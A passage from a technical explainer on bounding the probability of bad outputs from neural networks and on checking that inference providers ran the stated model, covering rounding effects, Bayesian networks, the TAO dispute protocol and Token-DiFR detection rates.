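where the bracket is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a particular bad answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the unsafe one. Five hundred samples from the unsafe model contain it about 50 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.0001. Five hundred samples from the original model would probably not contain it at all.

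This method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it doesn't give a guaranteed bound. If the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of bad answer that the original model does produce, the samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

### Networks with random weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights, and each run can draw a different set. *Dropout* randomly switches off neurons. Developers normally use it only in training, but some leave it on afterwards to measure how uncertain the network's outputs are.

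A Bayesian neural network becomes an ordinary network once its weights are drawn, so verifiers can estimate the probability that a random draw gives a network that is safe for every input in a region. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) bounds this probability by choosing ranges of weights and applying bound propagation to the weights and inputs together. If every network in a range is safe, the range's probability counts towards the lower bound. The method also bounds the network's average prediction, on which decisions are often based.

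For example, a network might output $wx$, where $w$ is sampled from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the output must be positive for every $x$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If $w$ is between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic puts the output between 0.5 and 4.5, so every $w$ in this range is safe. A sampled $w$ falls in this range with probability 95.4%, so the network is safe with at least that probability.

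Covering most of the networks with a single set of weight ranges becomes difficult as the number of weights grows. If there are 1,000 independent weights and each range covers 95.4% of its weight's distribution, the probability that all the weights fall within their ranges is only about $6 \times 10^{-21}$. To cover 95% of the networks, each range would have to extend about four standard deviations on either side of the mean, which makes the output bounds much wider.

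In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) start from safe ranges of weights and expand them step by step, using the network's gradient to choose the directions. Their bounds were up to 40% tighter than those of earlier methods on benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also explain that verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming can't be used directly because the weights are unknowns, and multiplying them through several layers creates nonlinear terms.

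*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates the probability that a network is robust by sampling sets of weights and checking each resulting network, with the error and confidence level fixed in advance. Dropout can switch $n$ neurons on or off in $2^n$ ways. A verifier could check all 1,024 cases for ten neurons, but larger networks need sampling or bounds that cover many cases together.

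### Rounding and sampling together

Rounding slightly changes the probabilities that a deployed language model samples from. A guarantee that covers every execution must therefore bound how much rounding can change the probability of a bad output.

The following bound is a derivation from the softmax formula. Suppose two executions process the same preceding text, and no logit differs between them by more than $h$. At a temperature of 1, each exponential in the formula changes by a factor between $e^{-h}$ and $e^{h}$. The sum in the denominator changes by a factor in the same range. If $P$ and $P'$ are a token's probabilities in the two executions, then

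$$e^{-2h}P \le P' \le e^{2h}P.$$

Multiplying over a text of $T$ tokens gives

$$e^{-2hT}\mu(s) \le \mu'(s) \le e^{2hT}\mu(s).$$

Since this holds for each text, it also holds for the total probability of all bad texts of up to $T$ tokens. At temperature $\tau$, $h$ becomes $h/\tau$, so lower temperatures magnify the effect.

| Largest change in a logit, $h$ | Factor for 32 tokens | Factor for 1,000 tokens |
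|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.0006 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 485 million |

If a bad 1,000-token answer has a probability of at most one in a million in one execution, its probability in every execution is at most 1.02 in a million when $h$ is 0.00001. When $h$ is 0.01, the calculated limit is 485, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1.

The larger factor assumes that rounding shifts every token's probability in the same direction by the maximum amount. If the errors in the log probabilities were independent, averaged zero and had a typical size of 0.02, they would mostly cancel, and the probability of a 1,000-token text would typically change by a factor of about 1.9. As with rounding errors in a sum, a guarantee can't rely on such cancellation.

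The measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that about 0.00001 is a realistic typical value of $h$ in float32, while 0.01 is too small for bfloat16. Because these measurements show typical changes rather than bounds, proving a value for $h$ would require a bound on rounding inside the whole network. Existing certifiers provide such a bound only for much smaller networks.

When outputs are sampled without truncation, a small change in the logits changes the probability of every short text only slightly. This is an advantage over greedy decoding, where even a tiny change in one logit can replace one text with another, so a text's probability can jump from 0 to 1.

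Slight differences in the probabilities a server returns can change the result for borderline prompts. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a BEAVER test with identical settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category for this reason. Each run's bounds are sound for the probabilities in that run. To cover other executions, a verifier could multiply its upper bound by $e^{2hT}$. For $T = 32$ tokens and $h = 0.01$, it would have to prove an upper bound of about 5.3% in one execution to guarantee at most 10% in all of them.

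Truncation breaks this argument, because a token can cross the cut-off. In the two-command example, the probabilities after "copy" are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose the program uses top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$. The first two probabilities add up to exactly 0.9, so in real arithmetic the program removes "delete". A float32 program gets a total just above its stored value of 0.9 and also removes it. A float64 program gets 0.8999999999999999, which is below the threshold, so it keeps "delete". The probability of deleting therefore rises from 0 to 0.10, which no factor $e^{2hT}$ can account for.

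For top-p sampling, a verifier can avoid the problem by bounding the probability of a bad output before truncation. The tokens that remain have a total probability of at least $p$, so rescaling multiplies each of their probabilities by at most $1/p$, whichever tokens they are. Apart from rounding in the running total, the truncated probability of any text of up to $T$ tokens in any execution is therefore at most

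$$\frac{e^{2hT}}{p^{T}}\,\mu(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the untruncated probability in the execution that the verifier examined. For 32 tokens, the factor $1/p^T$ is 1.4 when $p$ is 0.99, but 29 when $p$ is 0.9. Top-k sampling has no such fixed factor, because the $k$ most likely tokens may hold only a small share of the probability. A verifier for top-k would have to identify every token that could cross the cut-off and allow for both possibilities.

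## How can one execution be checked without repeating it exactly?

A proof about a network doesn't show that a server ran that network. Many companies sell access to openly published models, and their customers can't see what runs on the hardware. A provider could save money by storing the weights with fewer bits or switching to a smaller model. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

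The obvious check is to rerun the request on a trusted machine. With deterministic kernels and the same hardware, the results must match bit for bit. In most other cases, the results can differ even when both runs are correct, so the checker has to decide whether rounding could explain the difference.

### Genuine outputs and safe outputs

Let $r(x; E)$ again be the set of outputs that the stated network can produce on input $x$ in environment $E$. A safety proof shows that every output in this set satisfies a property $Q$. The checker instead receives one reported output $y^*$ and asks whether

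$$y^* \in r(x; E).$$

A genuine output can still be unsafe. In the earlier classifier where $B$ scores 1, a program that starts from $2^{24}$ predicts the wrong class, but a provider who honestly runs that program should pass the check. A provider who substitutes another model may also happen to return a safe answer. If a proof shows that every execution in $E$ satisfies the property, and the check establishes that $y^*$ came from one of them, then $y^*$ satisfies the property.

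The checker rarely knows the exact set of possible outputs, so it accepts anything within some tolerance. For example, the float32 sum of 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ is either $2^{24}$ or $2^{24}+2$, depending on the order of addition. A checker that uses the error bound for any order also accepts $2^{24}+4$, which no order produces. If the tolerance is instead based on machines that all add the ones first, the checker could accept only $2^{24}+2$, and would then reject an honest provider whose library starts from $2^{24}$.

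### A tolerance for each operator

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues) checks a model one *operator* at a time. An operator is a single step of the program, such as a matrix product or a softmax. The TAO protocol uses two kinds of tolerance.

The theoretical tolerance is an upper bound on how far rounding could move each output of an operator, given its inputs. For sums, it is essentially the any-order bound. For an operator with several steps, such as softmax, it adds the new rounding error at each step to the error passed on from earlier steps. It does not include errors from earlier operators, because that would make the bounds far too wide in a deep network.

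This tolerance is close to a proven limit, but it assumes standard IEEE arithmetic and relies on the GPU maker's stated error limits for functions such as the exponential. Its formulas also keep only the largest error terms and ignore rounding in the calculation of the bounds. A narrower tolerance treats rounding errors as independent and random, and holds for each sum with at least 99.93% confidence. For an operator with 4,096 outputs, that guarantee would still allow about three honestly computed values to fall outside the limit, although real errors are usually much smaller.

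The researchers set the measured tolerance by running 50 inputs per model on different types of NVIDIA GPU. For each operator, they compared the outputs from every pair of GPUs, recorded the largest difference at each percentile, and multiplied it by three to set the limit. For example, if half of an operator's outputs differed by at most 0.000001 in the worst comparison, and 99% by at most 0.00001, the limits at those percentiles would be 0.000003 and 0.00003.

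In the two language models tested, the measured errors were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. But no theorem guarantees that errors on a new GPU or with an unusual input will stay within the measured limits.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

TAO saves effort by examining individual operators only when someone disputes a result. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes the measured limits and *hashes* of the weights and the list of operators. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
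2. The provider runs the model, publishes hashes of the input and output, and puts down a deposit.
3. Anyone may rerun the request within a fixed period. If nobody objects, the result stands.
4. If a challenger's result differs by more than the measured limits, the provider divides the operators into consecutive groups and commits to the inputs and outputs of each group.
5. The challenger reruns the groups and names the first one whose outputs exceed the limits. This settles the inputs to that group, because the challenger has accepted everything before it.
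6. They divide that group in the same way, and continue until one operator remains.
7. If the provider's output for this operator lies outside the theoretical tolerance, the provider loses the deposit. Otherwise a committee reruns the operator and votes, using the measured limits.

With two groups per round, narrowing 4,096 operators to one takes 12 rounds. Yao and colleagues needed 11 to 13 rounds for four models: the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. During a dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of an ordinary run of the model.

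The reported 0.3% overhead for undisputed requests on Qwen3-8B measures the effect of software settings that make the libraries more repeatable. The models ran in float32, so a provider who normally uses bfloat16 could face a much larger slowdown. The figure also excludes the challenger's rerun, which is needed to detect a false result.

### Can a provider cheat within the limits?

To test the tolerances, the researchers simulated a provider who knows all the limits and adds small errors to many operators at once. The attack used the network's gradient to choose errors that would push its output towards a particular wrong class or token. For each input, it tried five targets, from close competitors of the original answer to very unlikely ones. The table gives the range of success rates across the five groups of targets.

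| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Theoretical, random errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*TAO*'s summary reports a highest attack success rate of 2.4% under theoretical bounds, but that figure is for the bounds that assume random errors. Under the worst-case bounds, which are the closest to a proof, the attacker could choose BERT's answer in more than half of attempts for the easiest targets. A bound that covers every honest run can therefore be loose enough to let an attacker change the answer.

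The measured limits stopped all 1,250 attacks on each model, even when the limits were made three times wider. This is good evidence that they withstand that attack, but a better one might succeed. The full procedure raised no disputes over honest runs on 1,000 inputs. By the $3/n$ rule for tests with no failures, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for similar inputs and hardware. A new type of GPU or a new kernel would need its own measurements.

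### Comparing tokens that share a seed

TAO needs access to values inside the model, whereas Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, needs only the provider's text, the model's weights and the random seed. It applies to programs that sample with the Gumbel-max trick. If provider and verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise to their logits, so they can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

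The verifier feeds the provider's whole text into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, which is faster than generating the text again. It also keeps one changed token from affecting the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the provider's text. If the provider reported token $t$, its score at temperature $\tau$ is

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + \tau g_i) - (\ell_t + \tau g_t),$$

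where $\ell_i$ are the verifier's logits and $g_i$ is the shared noise. The score is 0 when the verifier would have chosen the same token.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens have logits of 20, 19.875 and 18. The seed gives them noise of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the totals are 20.3, 20.375 and 18.2, and the verifier would choose the second token. If the provider reported the first, the score is 0.075, which a single bfloat16 rounding step could explain for logits of this size. If the provider reported the third, the score is 2.175, which is hard to attribute to rounding.

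One token is rarely enough to tell another model from the original, because even a model with 4-bit weights usually picks the same token. The verifier therefore caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

### How many tokens does the test need?

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts. Their honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, one or four at a time. They then introduced faults, such as a wrong seed or a KV cache stored in 8 bits.

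They report that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty system scores higher than an honest batch. It averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would reject most honest providers. They also give a rescaled figure for thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. If they used the standard rescaling, which fits their lowest values, that figure converts to the following average detection rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

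| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99% | 59% | 8% | Below 1% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | Below 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | Below 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Below 1% |

This was the hardest of the three models. When provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Averaging only the most extreme scores also helped detect rare faults.

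All these rates are measured, so a verifier that chooses a 1% false-alarm rate will get it only if future honest runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Even then, a provider tested once a day would face three or four false accusations a year. The experiment also drew the tokens in each batch at random from many texts. Scores within a single answer may be related, so one 300-token answer could well be less informative than the table suggests.

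Sharing a seed makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures how probable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. A provider can defeat that test by running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, which brings the average back to normal. Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the 4-bit model after this adjustment.

Few public services let customers set the seed and reproduce the noise, but greedy decoding needs no seed. The researchers used greedy decoding to test five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. Two had scores consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of those used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, not that the provider cheated. A dishonest provider could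 also get a low score by running the proper model only for greedy requests.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from four tokens, but the provider has to send these copies as extra data. The method also can't check the sampling, because a provider could write any text and then compute genuine activations for it.

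### Choosing the tolerance

The raw scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show why no single threshold works for every provider. The verifier ran the model on an H200 with vLLM. The last three columns show the results of applying three possible thresholds to the average score over a very large number of tokens.

| Provider's system | Tokens that match | Average score | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
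| Honest, H200 with vLLM | 99.9% | 0.00 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Honest, A100 with vLLM | 97% | 0.02 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Honest, H200 with HuggingFace software | 95% | 0.06 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 8-bit KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

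A limit of 0.07 accepts every honest provider but misses three of the four faults, while lowering it to 0.01 catches three faults but rejects two honest providers. All the faulty systems ran on the same type of GPU as the verifier, which is partly why some of them look more genuine than an honest system on an A100. The full detector separates the honest A100 system from the one with the 8-bit cache better than these averages do, because it caps rare large scores and counts tokens that the verifier's own truncation would have removed.

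Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest group because their differences were as large as those from an 8-bit cache. When they included these runs, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect. They let users decide which differences are acceptable, so the false-alarm rate depends on that choice about the deployment environment as well as on the test.

The same trade-off appears when someone checks a model file instead of an execution. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of files of quantised weights, found three different files that honest conversions of one model could produce, none of which matched the published file. A checker that must allow for several conversion environments cannot treat every difference as tampering. The smallest change the study's checker could detect was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, and it grew with the range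 of environments allowed.

That work also calculates that rechecking a random 1% of a file's blocks finds a single altered block only 1% of the time, but finds at least one of 300 altered blocks about 95% of the time. Random audits likewise work well against a provider who always runs the wrong model, but will probably miss one who changes a single important answer.

Other work changes the reference instead of the threshold. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a provider's logits with those of an idealised run at full precision, so no particular GPU serves as the standard. In this approach, rounding should produce a stable distribution of distances, and a substituted model or heavy quantisation should produce clearly larger ones. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) uses 8-bit integers with scaling factors that are powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a floating-point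 number's exponent, so it needs no rounding unless the result is too large or too small for the format. Within those limits, honest executions on different kernels must return identical bits, so the checker needs no tolerance.
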